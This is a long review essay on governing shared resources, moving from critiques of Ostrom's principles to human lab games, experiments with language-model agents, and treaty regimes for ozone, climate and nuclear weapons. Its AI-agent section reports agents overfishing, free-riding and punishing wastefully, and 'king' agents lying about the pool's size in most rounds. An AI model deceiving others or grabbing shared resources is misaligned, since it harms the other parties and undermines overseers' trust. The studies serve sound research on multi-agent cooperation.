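Ostrom acknowledged that she chose her lasting cases because they had lasted. Choosing cases this way can make a common feature look like the reason for success. Suppose that 900 out of 1,000 villages use graduated fines, and that one village in ten survives whether it uses them or not. Of the 100 survivors, 90 will have graduated fines, even though the fines made no difference. Researchers can detect this only by comparing the survivors with villages that failed. Ostrom included some failures, and Cox and colleagues included more, but failures tend to leave fewer records for historians to study.

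Long survival is also an imperfect measure of success. Berge and van Laerhoven describe Ostrom's measure as the survival of the resource over long periods, but a forest can survive under rules that exclude the poorest families or waste much of its value.

Coding old case studies adds other problems. The coders usually know whether an institution succeeded, and may judge its rules clearer or fairer if it did. Many sources also leave out information the coders need. Cox and colleagues could judge whether benefits matched contributions in only 22 of 77 cases, and the fieldworkers who recorded this may have done so because they thought it mattered. All three reviewers were at Indiana University, where Ostrom had developed the principles. To limit any bias towards the principles, they used the lower rating when two reviewers disagreed about how strongly a study supported them. Studies that never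 mentioned the principles supported them about as well as studies that set out to test them, which makes it less likely that researchers simply found what Ostrom had taught them to look for.

Telling causes from effects is harder still. Two statistical studies found that forests and irrigation systems with guards did better. But a study of 95 community forests in India found that those with guards were in worse condition, which it attributed to villagers hiring guards because their forests were already in trouble. It is just as easy to give guards too much credit, because a village where people trust each other may find it easier both to pay for guards and to look after its trees. Frances Cleaver, an anthropologist, described villages in western Zimbabwe where people preferred to spend time reaching agreement over water rather than impose penalties. The village that seemed to manage its water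 best also did unusually well at farming and organising social events, so its rules may have been more a result of its ability to cooperate than the cause of it.

In 2001 the political scientist Arun Agrawal counted more than thirty conditions that leading writers on the commons had proposed for managing shared resources successfully, and argued that case studies could not test them all. If each condition is either present or absent, thirty of them make more than a billion combinations. With so many conditions, a researcher can easily find one to explain a success or failure afterwards. Agrawal also thought the field had paid too little attention to outside forces such as markets, population growth and the state.

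Ostrom accepted much of this criticism. She called for repeated studies of many sites using the same measurements, and helped set up such a programme for forests. She also turned to laboratory experiments, in which researchers can change one condition at a time. The eight principles are easier to defend than the longer lists because other researchers have tested each of them against failures as well as successes. The evidence supports treating them as features to look for when designing an institution, but it is not strong enough to predict that a community with all eight will succeed.

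### Who gains from the rules

A list of principles can also hide who is in charge. Cox and colleagues cite critics who worry that users may have a right to change the rules on paper while a few powerful families or outside officials control what happens in practice. In 2019, Morrison and colleagues argued more broadly that research on polycentric governance often treated the many centres as though they had similar influence. Some centres have more formal authority, while others gain influence through the choices they make when putting rules into practice, or by persuading people to see a problem in a certain way. For example, a fishing company might be only one of twelve members on a council but control the only data on how many fish are left.

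Ostrom had taken some account of power. In *Reformulating the Commons*, each user compares the benefits of the old rules with those of the new ones. A user gains from a change if the improvement outweighs the combined burden of negotiating the new rules, adjusting to them, and monitoring them. The rules can change even if some users don't gain, provided those who do form a coalition large enough to win under the existing rules for making decisions.

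Suppose that six of ten users would each gain 3 from a new rule, after costs, and the other four would each lose 8. The group would lose 14 in total. The rule could still pass by majority vote, but it would fail if everyone had to agree. A small elite with a veto can also do harm by blocking a change that would help almost everyone else.

In her account, the outcome also depends on who enforces the rule. If the six have to enforce it themselves, four angry neighbours will make that harder, so the six have a reason to offer them better terms. If the state enforces it, the six can ignore the other four. State support, which helped the Californian users deal with those who refused to cooperate, can therefore also help a local majority or elite exploit its neighbours.

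Defenders of polycentric governance can answer that central agencies have the same problem on a larger scale. The Newfoundland fishers saw the danger to the cod before the department did, but had no way to overrule the department. Defenders can also cite Elinor Ostrom's point that several centres give people more chances to correct abuses. Having several centres helps only if people who lose in one have the means to appeal to another, and if the second does not depend on the same powerful interests. The design principles do not guarantee either condition, and the number of institutions in a system does not show whether it meets them.

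## Experiments with people and AI agents in shared-resource games

Field researchers could seldom tell whether good rules had made people cooperate or had been written by people who already cooperated. Cause and effect are easier to separate in a laboratory, where an experimenter can let some groups talk and forbid others to. If the groups are otherwise alike, talking probably explains any difference in their results. Elinor Ostrom ran such experiments with the economists James Walker and Roy Gardner.

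### Talking and fining

In *Covenants with and without a Sword* (1992), Ostrom, Walker and Gardner describe a game in which eight participants each received 25 tokens a round. They could put each token into a safe investment with a fixed return, or into a shared resource whose return per token fell as the group used it more. With *X* tokens in the resource, each token there earned 18 − *X*/4 units more than in the safe investment. The group did best with 36 tokens in the resource, which earned 9 extra units each, or 324 in total. But a participant who added a token kept all of that token's return, while the other seven bore most of the resulting fall in returns. Eight participants who each considered only their own earnings would put in 64 tokens between them, which would earn 2 extra units each, or 128 in total, about 39% of the best possible yield.

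Groups that could neither talk nor punish did even worse than that. Other groups held a discussion but could not enforce promises. In some groups, a participant could pay a fee to impose a larger fine on someone else. A few groups talked first and then voted on whether to have fines.

| Condition | Share of the best possible yield | After subtracting fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| No talk, no fines | 21% | 21% |
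| Fines only | 37% | 9% |
| One discussion | 55% | 55% |
| Repeated discussion | 73% | 73% |
| One discussion, with fines that the experimenters imposed | 85% | 67% |
| One discussion, after which the group voted for fines | 93% | 90% |
| One discussion, after which the group voted against fines | 56% | 56% |

When participants could fine each other but not talk, they ended up worse off than with no fines, because they spent so much on punishing each other. Talk alone more than doubled the yield, although a theory that assumes purely selfish players predicts that unenforceable promises change nothing. Groups that talked and then chose to have fines did best, and they rarely had to use them. This fits the evidence from Valencia, where farmers followed rules they had made themselves and the fines were a few pennies.

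However, only a handful of groups played in each condition, and the groups that voted for fines may have been more cooperative to begin with. Talk also worked less well when each person could do more damage. Groups that talked repeatedly reached 99% of the best yield when each person had 10 tokens, but less when each had 25.

Participants may also fine people who cooperate. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner saw some participants fine others who had used the resource sparingly, apparently in revenge for earlier fines. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter found much more of this in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008), which compared students in 16 cities. The students played in groups of four, contributed to a common project over ten rounds, and could pay to reduce each other's earnings. In Boston, participants mostly punished people who gave less than they did. In Athens and Muscat, they punished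 people who gave more than they did almost as heavily as people who gave less. With punishment available, average contributions ranged from about 18 of 20 tokens in Boston to about 6 in Athens. Punishment of generous contributors was more common in places with a weaker rule of law. Giving many parties the power to punish therefore doesn't guarantee cooperation, because some may use it against those who cooperate.

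### A disaster that only the group can prevent

In Ostrom's game, overuse lowered everyone's income gradually. In *The Collective-Risk Social Dilemma and the Prevention of Simulated Dangerous Climate Change* (2008), Milinski and colleagues designed a game with a sudden loss. Six students each received €40, and in each of ten rounds a student could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the account reached €120 by the end, everyone kept what they had left. If it fell short, all six lost their remaining money with a probability they knew from the start.

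If everyone paid the fair share of €20, each person was certain to keep €20, but if nobody paid, each person kept €40 unless disaster struck.

| Chance of disaster if the group falls short | Groups that reached the target | Average money kept if all pay the fair share | Average money kept if nobody pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 of 10 | €20 | €4 |
| 50% | 1 of 10 | €20 | €20 |
| 10% | 0 of 10 | €20 | €36 |

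Students had good reason to let the group fail when the risk was 10%. When it was 90%, success was worth five times as much as doing nothing, yet half of the groups still missed the target, most of them narrowly. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) reports a human success rate of 50–60% at high risk, a figure that also includes a later experiment. People respond to danger, but even a large and well-understood danger doesn't reliably make them cooperate.

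Those students knew how much they needed to raise. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested the effect of removing that knowledge in *Climate Negotiations under Scientific Uncertainty* (2012). Their participants played in groups of ten and could propose targets and make pledges before they contributed. Some groups knew that the threshold for preventing the disaster was 150 units, while others knew only that it lay between 100 and 200. Most groups with a known threshold avoided the disaster, but groups with an unknown threshold contributed so little that disaster was almost certain. Uncertainty about the disaster's severity made little difference.

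Uncertainty about the threshold can remove the incentive to contribute. Suppose that a disaster would cost each of ten people €15, and that each unit contributed towards preventing it costs the contributor €1. If the group has 149 units and needs 150, the last unit saves its contributor €15. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200, one more unit within that range lowers the risk by 1 percentage point. That is worth 15 cents to the contributor and €1.50 to the group, so each person leaves it to the others. A unit would be worth more than €1 to its contributor if the range were narrower than 15 units. In *Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg found that cooperation returned when they made the range narrow enough. Nobody knows how capable an AI system has to be before it is dangerous, or how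 much precaution is enough, and informed opinion on both varies widely.

Most participants in these experiments were students who played for small sums, and one person made each decision. A company's decisions go through managers and investors, and a state's go through ministries and elections. Either may have much more to gain by cheating than a student does. Because the experimenters controlled the conditions, the results are good evidence that talk and a known threshold can cause people to cooperate. They are weaker evidence about how strongly these would influence a company or a state.

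### AI agents share a lake

Since 2024, researchers have run similar games with AI agents. These experiments can test institutions among AI systems that share a resource, such as computing power, which makes them relevant to the proposals for markets of agents. They provide little evidence about institutions that govern AI companies, because an agent in a game gets its goal from its instructions and training, while a company has owners and lawyers and can lobby a government.

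*Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) introduced GovSim, the most widely used of these games. In its fishing version, five copies of a language model fish for up to twelve months in a shared lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. At the start of each month, each agent privately chooses its catch. The simulation carries out all five choices at once and makes them public, and the agents then discuss them in ordinary language. At the end of the month, the remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit. If fewer than 5 tons are left, the stock collapses and the game ends. Starting from a full lake, the agents can take 10 tons each every month without depleting it. If they take 15 tons each, the remaining 25 tons grow back to only 50, and taking 15 each again would empty the lake.

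Only the most powerful models of the time ever sustained the resource, and the best of them did so in fewer than 54% of runs. Communication between the agents was key to success, as it had been for Ostrom's participants. These results are more than two years old, so the 54% doesn't measure what current models can do.

*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishing version, in which GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o had originally succeeded. Both again sustained the fish stock for all twelve months in all three runs. GPT-3.5 and every Llama and Mistral model tested depleted it within two months. Of the models the original study had not tested, DeepSeek-V3 succeeded, but GPT-4o-mini failed in the first month, when its five agents caught 20 tons each and emptied the lake before they had spoken to each other.

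Greed may not have been the main cause. Curvo and colleagues also repeated a version in which they told the agents that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. With that hint, GPT-4o-mini took the largest sustainable catch in all twelve months. Average survival rose from two months to twelve for Llama-3-8B and from one to twelve for GPT-3.5. The hint contained no rule or penalty, but it gave the agents the sustainable catch, so they no longer had to work it out.

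Curvo and colleagues then replaced the lake with a house where rubbish piled up and each agent had to give up time to remove it. The arithmetic was the same as in the fishing game, yet most of the models that had ruined the lake kept the house habitable for the whole year. The way AI agents behave in one game may therefore be a poor guide to how they will behave in another with the same incentives.

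### Do agents that reason cooperate less?

Ostrom's participants did best when they chose to have fines. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents a similar choice in SanctSim, a game they adapted from Gürerk and colleagues' experiment with people. Seven copies of a model play fifteen rounds without talking. In each round, an agent joins either a group whose members can reward and punish each other or a group without sanctions. It then decides how many of its 20 tokens to contribute to its group's project. The game multiplies the contributions by 1.6 and shares the result equally among the group's members. If all seven are in one group, a contributed token returns 1.6 tokens to the group but only about 0.23 to its contributor, so a selfish agent contributes nothing.

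In the group with sanctions, each member has another 20 tokens to spend on rewards and punishments. Each token spent on a reward gives the recipient one token, and each token spent on punishment takes three from the member being punished. In the table, a free rider is an agent that contributed 5 tokens or fewer in a round.

| Players | Average contribution (of 20) | Choices of the group with sanctions | Free riders |
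|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% (in the final rounds) | not given |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 12.6 | 70% | 30% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 69% |

The last three are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues concluded that better reasoning doesn't necessarily lead to cooperation and may impair it.

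The comparison can't show that reasoning was the cause, because the models differ in many other ways. When o3-mini ran at three levels of reasoning effort, its average contribution rose with the effort, from 9.3 to 11.1 to 12.6 tokens, although free riders were most common at the highest level. Later evidence, described below, shows that switching on reasoning in the same models can help a group survive. All the models in SanctSim are also now old.

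AI agents and people used sanctions differently. People punished more often than they rewarded, by a ratio of 1.66 to 1, while the AI groups that cooperated well used rewards almost exclusively. Agents running o3-mini at high effort punished more than any other model and earned an average of 37 tokens a round. They would have earned 40 if nobody had contributed or punished, and about 47.5 with their actual contributions and no punishment. Rewards only move tokens from one agent to another, so punishment must have caused the loss of about 10.5 tokens. Fines also used up gains from cooperation in Ostrom's experiments when participants could fine each other but not talk.

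### The same disaster, with AI players

In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents almost exactly the game that Milinski's students had played, with six players, 40 units each and a target of 120. Over 3,950 games, they tested one model from each of five companies: GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.20, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. They chose models that companies might use to run many agents at once, rather than the most capable ones available.

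When six copies of one model played together, four of the five models paid about the fair share at every level of risk above zero. Four of the five also paid at zero risk, when their money could achieve nothing. In separate questions, several models correctly identified which choice paid better at a given risk, but their contributions hardly changed. Neutral wording made little difference. When agents were told that only their own earnings mattered, most contributions at zero risk fell, but only GPT-5.6 Luna paid little at low risk and the fair share at high risk.

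At a 90% risk, a group that steadily contributes the fair share does better than the students did. At a 10% risk, its players keep 20 units each, when they would have kept 36 on average if nobody had contributed. The students responded to the level of danger, while most of these models followed something close to a fixed habit of contributing. That habit is useful against a danger the designers foresaw, but it is poor evidence that agents would notice a new danger and contribute more to prevent it, or stop wasting resources on one that had passed.

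### What happens in larger groups

Most of these games have fewer than ten players. Willis, Zhao and colleagues used groups of up to 256 in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026). Running that many language models in every round would be expensive, so they asked each of three small models to write strategies in advance and turn them into computer programs. They asked for strategies that served the group in half of the instructions and selfish ones in the other half. The models produced 9,216 programs for three games: a public good, a collective risk and a common-pool resource.

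They then simulated 512 users, each with an AI assistant that followed one of these programs. After each set of games, users tended to copy the model and the attitude of others who had earned more. The table shows how well the population did after 2,000 such steps, from 0% for the worst possible total to 100% for the best.

| Game | In groups of 4 | In groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Public good | 65% | 4% |
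| Collective risk | 57% | 23% |
| Common-pool resource | 91% | 15% |

Within a group, a selfish agent usually earns more than a cooperative one. Cooperation can spread only if some groups contain so many cooperators that they clearly outperform the rest. If half of the users choose the cooperative attitude, one in 16 groups of four consists entirely of cooperators. With groups of 64, this almost never happens, so users see little sign that cooperative groups do better.

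Large groups did better in the field studies, where irrigation systems with up to 475 users did as well as small ones, perhaps because the farmers had guards, rules and neighbours who knew them. The agents in the simulation were anonymous, could not talk to or punish each other, and saw only how many others had cooperated in the previous round. The experiment shows what may happen to large groups of agents without institutions. It did not test whether institutions would help, though Willis and colleagues suggest reputation systems, communication and limits on what agents can do as ways to prevent such a decline.

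Huynh and colleagues also simulated imitation, and found that it can favour cooperation when users compare many small groups. If five players pay the full 20 units and the sixth skips the last round and pays 18, the group ends with 118 units and misses the target. At a 90% risk, the five keep 2 units each on average and the sixth keeps 2.2, though all six would have kept 20 if the sixth had paid in full. If those six are the whole population, users will copy the sixth because it kept the most. If the population has 30 members who play in many different groups, users can see that members of successful groups earn about ten times as much. At moderate and high risk, imitation then favoured the model that paid the exact fair share.

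This supports LaCroix and Mohseni's case for small groups, though here too a failed group harms only itself.

### Bosses and kings

Players in the games described so far all had equal power. In 2011 the economist James Cox, with Ostrom and Walker, ran an experiment in which some participants had more power than others. Each group of four shared $120. Each dollar a participant took was worth a third of a dollar to that person, while each dollar left in the pool paid a quarter of a dollar to each of the four. A participant who took $3 gained $1 but gave up 75 cents from the pool, and the other three lost $2.25 between them. In some groups one person was a "king", who chose after the others and could take everything that was left. The 19 kings each played once and took $18.16 on average.

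Human behaviour also depended on how the experimenters described the game. In a version with equivalent payoffs, participants began with their own money and decided how much to put into a common fund. Kings took only $0.63 on average in this version.

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) turned this into a game of up to twelve rounds for four copies of an AI model. Whatever the agents leave in the pool doubles, up to $120, but the pool collapses if they leave less than $12. A boss moves last but can take at most $30. A king can take everything, and in one version can also lie to the others about how much the pool contains. Borah tested eleven models, with five runs of each version. Compared with groups of equals, the share of runs in which the pool survived fell by about 35% with a boss, 73% with a king and 87% with a king who could lie.

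The kings mostly reduced their own earnings too. A GPT-4o-mini king took about $73 in the first round and depleted the pool immediately, which earned it roughly $25. If all four agents had taken $15 a round, each would have earned $20 a round, or $240 over the game. In a separate test, the same model correctly answered every question about how much it could take without depleting the pool. GPT-4o kings, by contrast, took $17.40 in the first round, close to the human average, and their pool survived in all five runs with a king and in three of five when the king could lie. Across the six models that Borah checked for lying, kings misreported the size of the pool in 108 of 115 rounds.

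Five runs per model give only a rough estimate. The game also left out anything that might have restrained a king, since the other agents could not talk, refuse to take part or remove him. The experiment therefore didn't test a single authority that courts or partner governments could stop, and it doesn't show how well such checks would work.

### Agents that write their own laws

Ostrom found that lasting communities usually let their members change the rules. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tested this with AI agents. Rehm, who works at Meta, extended GovSim so that its five agents could write laws as short computer programs. A law might limit catches, fine offenders, move money through a common treasury or expel a member. Before each vote, the simulation ran the proposal on a copy of the game and gave voters a summary of its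 effects. If a majority approved, the law took effect and stayed in force.

Each agent needed 7 units of fish a round, so the group of five needed 35. The lake could supply 50 in the abundant version and 28 in the tightest, enough for only four agents. Rehm tested eight models with five runs each, and counted a run as a success if it lasted twelve rounds and nobody starved. A group that expelled a member could still succeed.

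In the abundant version, 75% of groups that could make laws succeeded, compared with 52.5% of groups that could not. Both kinds of group could talk, so the gain was in addition to any benefit from talking. The difference would be statistically significant as a single test, but it was not after Rehm corrected for running six tests. When the lake could barely feed everyone, 5% of each kind of group succeeded. When it could not feed everyone, 2.5% of groups that could make laws succeeded, and none of the others did.

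In *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), cooperation also broke down under scarcity. Four agents shared an energy reserve and could not communicate, and each was told only to keep its own supply going. GPT, Gemini and Grok agents all preserved the reserve as long as demand did not exceed its maximum refill rate. When demand was 20% above that rate, they overdrew the reserve within five to seven rounds, which reduced their own later supply. A calculation with the same rules showed that more patient agents could have sustained the reserve.

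Rehm's agents often recognized what would save the group but voted against it. Proposals to expel a named member made up 17% of all proposals, and fewer than 2% of them passed. In the tightest version, most of the expulsion proposals would have removed two or more agents at once. Agents almost never voted for a proposal that would expel them, and the other agents rarely voted for it either.

Giving one agent the power to pass laws alone raised success in the tightest version from 2.5% to 15%, which was not a significant improvement. These dictators also passed fewer laws than majorities did, so the result is weak evidence about concentrated authority in general. A common treasury with 100 units in it raised success to 27.5%, mostly because agents voted to share the money and could keep all five members. Switching on extended reasoning also raised success to 27.5%, but all of those groups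 had removed someone. This finding counts against a simple link between reasoning and selfishness.

The way Rehm presented a law to AI voters mattered as much as its content. He varied when a law removing a member would take effect. When the summary named the member and the removal was immediate, 8% of voters approved. When the summary named nobody and the removal would happen only in a later crisis, 55% approved. Showing voters the full text of the law did not close the gap. People may well react similarly, but Rehm did not test them. At least among AI agents, whoever controls what appears on the ballot has a good deal of power over the result, even if every agent has a vote.

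### Mixed groups and groups of one model

Pluralists might hope that a group of different AI models would do better than copies of one model, because the different models would correct each other. Curvo and colleagues tested this in the fishing game by mixing DeepSeek-V3, which had sustained the fish stock, with GPT-4o-mini, which had depleted it.

| Members of the group | Runs that lasted twelve months | Average months survived |
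|---|---|---|
| 5 DeepSeek-V3 | All | 12 |
| 4 DeepSeek-V3, 1 GPT-4o-mini | All | 12 |
| 3 DeepSeek-V3, 2 GPT-4o-mini | A third | 6.3 |
| 2 DeepSeek-V3, 3 GPT-4o-mini | None | 1 |
| 1 DeepSeek-V3, 4 GPT-4o-mini | None | 1.3 |
| 5 GPT-4o-mini | None | 1 |

When one GPT-4o-mini agent joined four DeepSeek agents, it overfished in the first month. The others then proposed a limit of 10 tons each, and it agreed. Discussion let the better model correct the worse one, but only if enough fish were left by the first discussion. A group could fail even when most of its agents were good fishers. Four GPT-4-turbo agents with one GPT-4o-mini agent lasted less than four months on average, although five GPT-4-turbo agents survived the whole year. None of the mixed groups did better than five copies of DeepSeek-V3.

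Huynh and colleagues found a similar pattern in the disaster game. When most members contributed exactly the fair share, one agent that stopped contributing in the last round often made the whole group fail. A group whose members contributed more than necessary could absorb the loss. This margin of safety helped mixed groups, but variety by itself did not protect them from their least cooperative member. The result is close to what weakest-link theory predicts. Neither experiment tested the main argument for variety, which is that different members might notice different dangers.

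Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, came closer to testing that. They told AI agents what relationship they had with each other, such as trust or distrust. In GovSim, groups with friendly relations generally sustained the lake better than groups with hostile ones, though not always better than groups given no relationship. In another experiment, three different models answered difficult factual questions, read each other's answers and revised their own. Teams with friendly relations usually gave fewer correct final answers than teams given no relationship, and in some cases they agreed more often but were right less often when they agreed. Friendly relations can therefore help agents share a resource but make them worse at catching each other's mistakes, which overseers would need them to do.

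## The record of global agreements, central and fragmented

Participants in an experiment have to follow the experimenter's rules, but a state can refuse to sign a treaty, break it or withdraw from it. Some treaties have worked anyway. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) looked to the history of such agreements for lessons about AI. They call an issue centralised to the extent that a single global body governs it. Trade is highly centralised, because most of it comes under the World Trade Organization (WTO). Environmental policy, with its hundreds of separate treaties, is highly fragmented.

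### What a central body gains and loses

A central body has more power over states and other institutions. The WTO's rules became so strong that negotiators of environmental treaties avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with them. Without a central body, contradictions between agreements can last for decades. Under the ozone treaty of 1987, companies replaced ozone-damaging chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which don't damage the ozone layer but are potent greenhouse gases. Meanwhile, governments were trying to limit greenhouse gases under separate climate treaties, and no body had the authority to reconcile the two efforts. Governments agreed to phase down HFCs only in 2016 (Cihon and colleagues date the agreement to 2015), and the phase-down will take decades.

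Participating in one body also takes fewer resources than participating in many. Each additional treaty adds meetings to attend and reports to file, which is hardest on poor countries and campaign groups.

On the other side, large agreements are slow. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. In 1947, 19 countries needed eight months to agree on tariff cuts of 26%. The trade talks that began in 1986 had 125 parties and took 91 months to reach cuts of 38%. (Those talks also covered services and patents, so the number of countries was not the only reason for the delay.)

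Central bodies can also be brittle. They give lobbyists a single target, and when one fails, everything it covers fails with it. Cihon and colleagues mention the International Labour Organization's trouble reforming itself in the 1990s, but the WTO, the most powerful institution in their study, has since become a better example. Its appeals body stopped working in December 2019 because one member, the United States, had blocked the appointment of new judges. Some other members then set up a substitute appeals procedure among themselves.

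It is hard for a treaty to have both many members and strict rules. The negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change left out most legal obligations so that the American president could join without the Senate's approval. The United States has since left twice. Smaller agreements sometimes attract countries that avoid the main one. Some observers credit an American-led partnership in Asia and the Pacific with obtaining nonbinding climate commitments from countries that the Kyoto Protocol did not bind.

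Having many bodies allows forum shopping, in which governments or campaigners take an issue to whichever body suits them. Rich countries moved talks on intellectual property from a United Nations trade body to a specialised agency and then to the WTO, over the protests of developing countries, and got their way. But campaigners against landmines, frustrated with slow talks under a United Nations weapons convention, switched forums too and won a ban in a separate treaty. The United States, Russia and China never joined it. An AI treaty without the United States and China would not cover most of the developers it was meant to restrain.

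Cihon and colleagues think policy coordination could favour either a central body or separate ones. One body can prevent contradictory rules, but separate bodies can also adjust to each other, as when a patchwork of trade agreements merged into the WTO over decades. They conclude that a well-designed central body could be better than fragmentation, but a badly designed one that nobody can replace could be worse. They recommended watching whether the existing AI bodies organised themselves before deciding whether to centralise.

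Their cases show that each of these effects can happen, but not how often. The Institute for Law & AI's *International AI Institutions* reviews 35 institutions often invoked as models for AI and 24 that are rarely considered. If half of these 59 had succeeded, a writer could find six successes as easily as six failures. States may also give a central body real power only when they already agree, in which case their agreement explains both the strong institution and the good result. Cihon and colleagues make a similar point about the WTO, the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund, which had American support and may only have reflected American power. A closer look at three well-known regimes can help separate the effect of the institutions from the effect of easier or harder circumstances, though it can't remove this problem.

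### Ozone: few producers and a reason to join

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were common in refrigerators and spray cans when scientists discovered that they destroy the ozone layer, which blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet light. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required members to halve their use of the main CFCs, and later amendments required them to end it almost entirely. Every member of the United Nations has joined. Use of ozone-depleting chemicals has fallen by about 99%, and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 condition around 2040.

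The circumstances were favourable. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter. These companies could develop and sell substitutes, so they could tolerate a ban that also applied to their competitors. American officials estimated that cutting CFCs would benefit the United States even if no other country did, because it would prevent so many skin cancers.

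The Montreal Protocol gave countries outside it reasons to join. Members stopped trading with them in CFCs and in many products that contained CFCs. Suppose staying out saves a country $50 million a year, and it earns $10 million a year selling refrigerators to each of ten other countries. If three of the ten have joined, it loses $30 million in sales by staying out, so it stays out. If six have joined, it loses $60 million and does better to join, which increases the pressure on the next country. Developing countries also received about ten extra years to comply and help from a fund that richer members financed. China and India joined after members agreed to create the fund.

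Governments report their own production and trade to a small secretariat, which has no inspectors. Independent laboratories measure the gases in the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising since about 2012, although governments reported almost no production. Measuring stations in South Korea and Japan helped trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down, and emissions soon fell.

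The members together can suspend a violator's rights under the treaty, including its right to trade in the controlled chemicals, but they usually offer help first. When Russia could not meet the 1996 deadline for ending production, the members restricted its exports, and donors paid to close the factories that made the chemicals.

One treaty thus set the limits, national governments enforced them on companies, and scientists outside both could detect cheating. Frontier AI also has few producers, but they have no safer product that would be as profitable. A secret training run also emits no gas that a laboratory in another country could measure.

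### Climate: from binding targets to pledges

Greenhouse gases come from almost every part of an economy, so climate negotiators could not limit them through a deal with a few companies. Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, rich countries agreed to cut their emissions to about 5% below 1990 levels, on average, between 2008 and 2012. Developing countries, including China, had no targets.

Under the Kyoto Protocol, governments reported their emissions and teams of experts reviewed the reports. A country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus 30%, and could not sell emission permits in the meantime. But it could avoid the penalty by leaving the treaty or refusing a new target. The United States never ratified the treaty, and Canada withdrew when it was on course to miss its target. The remaining countries complied, partly because they could buy permits and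 partly because industry in the former Soviet bloc had collapsed. The world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by about half between 1990 and 2012.

Talks in Copenhagen in 2009 failed to produce a binding successor to the Kyoto Protocol. Elinor Ostrom argued in 2010 that people should not wait for one. She accepted that climate change needed global policies, but she expected them to work badly without efforts by cities, companies and households. Many of those efforts also bring local benefits, such as cleaner air in a city that burns less coal and lower bills for a family that insulates its house. She thought people were more likely to trust that others were doing their share in small and medium-sized communities than across the world. Different places could also try different policies and copy what worked. For example, a utility in Sacramento sent 35,000 customers a comparison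 of their energy use with their neighbours', and those customers cut their use by 2% more than customers who received ordinary bills.

Local benefits explain why such efforts happen and why they are limited. Suppose that a cut in emissions costs a country $50 million and prevents $100 million of climate damage worldwide, including only $2 million in that country. The country has little reason to act. If the cut also brings it cleaner air worth $55 million, it should make the cut whatever other countries do. If the cleaner air is worth only $30 million, the country would lose $18 million by making the cut, even though the world as a whole would gain.

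Ostrom also warned that people might find ways to be paid for apparent cuts. This was already happening under Kyoto. Factories in China and India earned valuable credits for destroying HFC-23, a by-product of making a refrigerant, and some appear to have produced more of it to destroy it.

The Paris Agreement moved closer to her approach. Each country sets its own target and reports on its progress, and experts review the reports, but nobody can punish a country that falls short. Some later results fit her argument well. Solar panels became about 90% cheaper during the 2010s, after countries such as Germany subsidised demand and Chinese manufacturers expanded production, and other countries could then buy them at the lower price. Projected warming this century has fallen from between 3 and 4°C under 2015 policies to a little under 3°C under 2025 policies. But global fossil carbon dioxide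 emissions were more than a tenth higher in 2024 than in 2010. One of the clearest reductions came under a common cap with fines, in the European Union's carbon market, where covered emissions have fallen by about half since 2005.

Nobody knows what emissions would have been without these efforts, and a stricter global treaty might have lost more members. The record suggests that polycentric action can lower the cost of solving a problem but leaves much of the remaining expensive work undone.

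It also helps that emissions add up. Ostrom pointed out that emissions can do significant harm without passing a threshold, so every ton avoided is worth something even if other countries do nothing. In Hirshleifer's terms, cutting emissions depends on the sum of countries' efforts, whereas containing a dangerous AI system depends on the weakest link.

### Nuclear weapons: inspectors and unequal rights

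In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put all dangerous nuclear work under one international authority, much as some single-project plans would do with AI. The Soviet Union rejected it. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) cites a study of the plan by Zaidi and Dafoe, who argue that states must first overcome mistrust and the fear that others will exploit them.

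States later settled for less, founding the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957 and opening the Non-Proliferation Treaty for signature in 1968. The treaty allows five states (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China) to have nuclear weapons and forbids its other members from acquiring them. In return, the others get access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the five will pursue disarmament.

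IAEA inspectors measure nuclear material, seal containers and install cameras in countries without nuclear weapons. They aim to notice in time if about 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly enough for a bomb, goes missing. They do not inspect the weapons programmes of the five recognised nuclear powers.

Other safeguards supplement the inspectors. Brazil and Argentina, once nuclear rivals, run a joint agency that inspects both countries. A group of exporting states restricts sales of sensitive equipment, and intelligence agencies look for hidden plants. In the 1970s the United States put heavy pressure on South Korea and Taiwan, which relied on its protection, to give up their weapons programmes.

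These layers have caught some violations that the inspectors missed. Before 1991, Iraq ran a secret programme while inspectors regularly visited its declared facilities. After the programme was discovered, the IAEA introduced a new agreement that gives inspectors wider access in countries that accept it. In 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed a hidden enrichment plant at Natanz.

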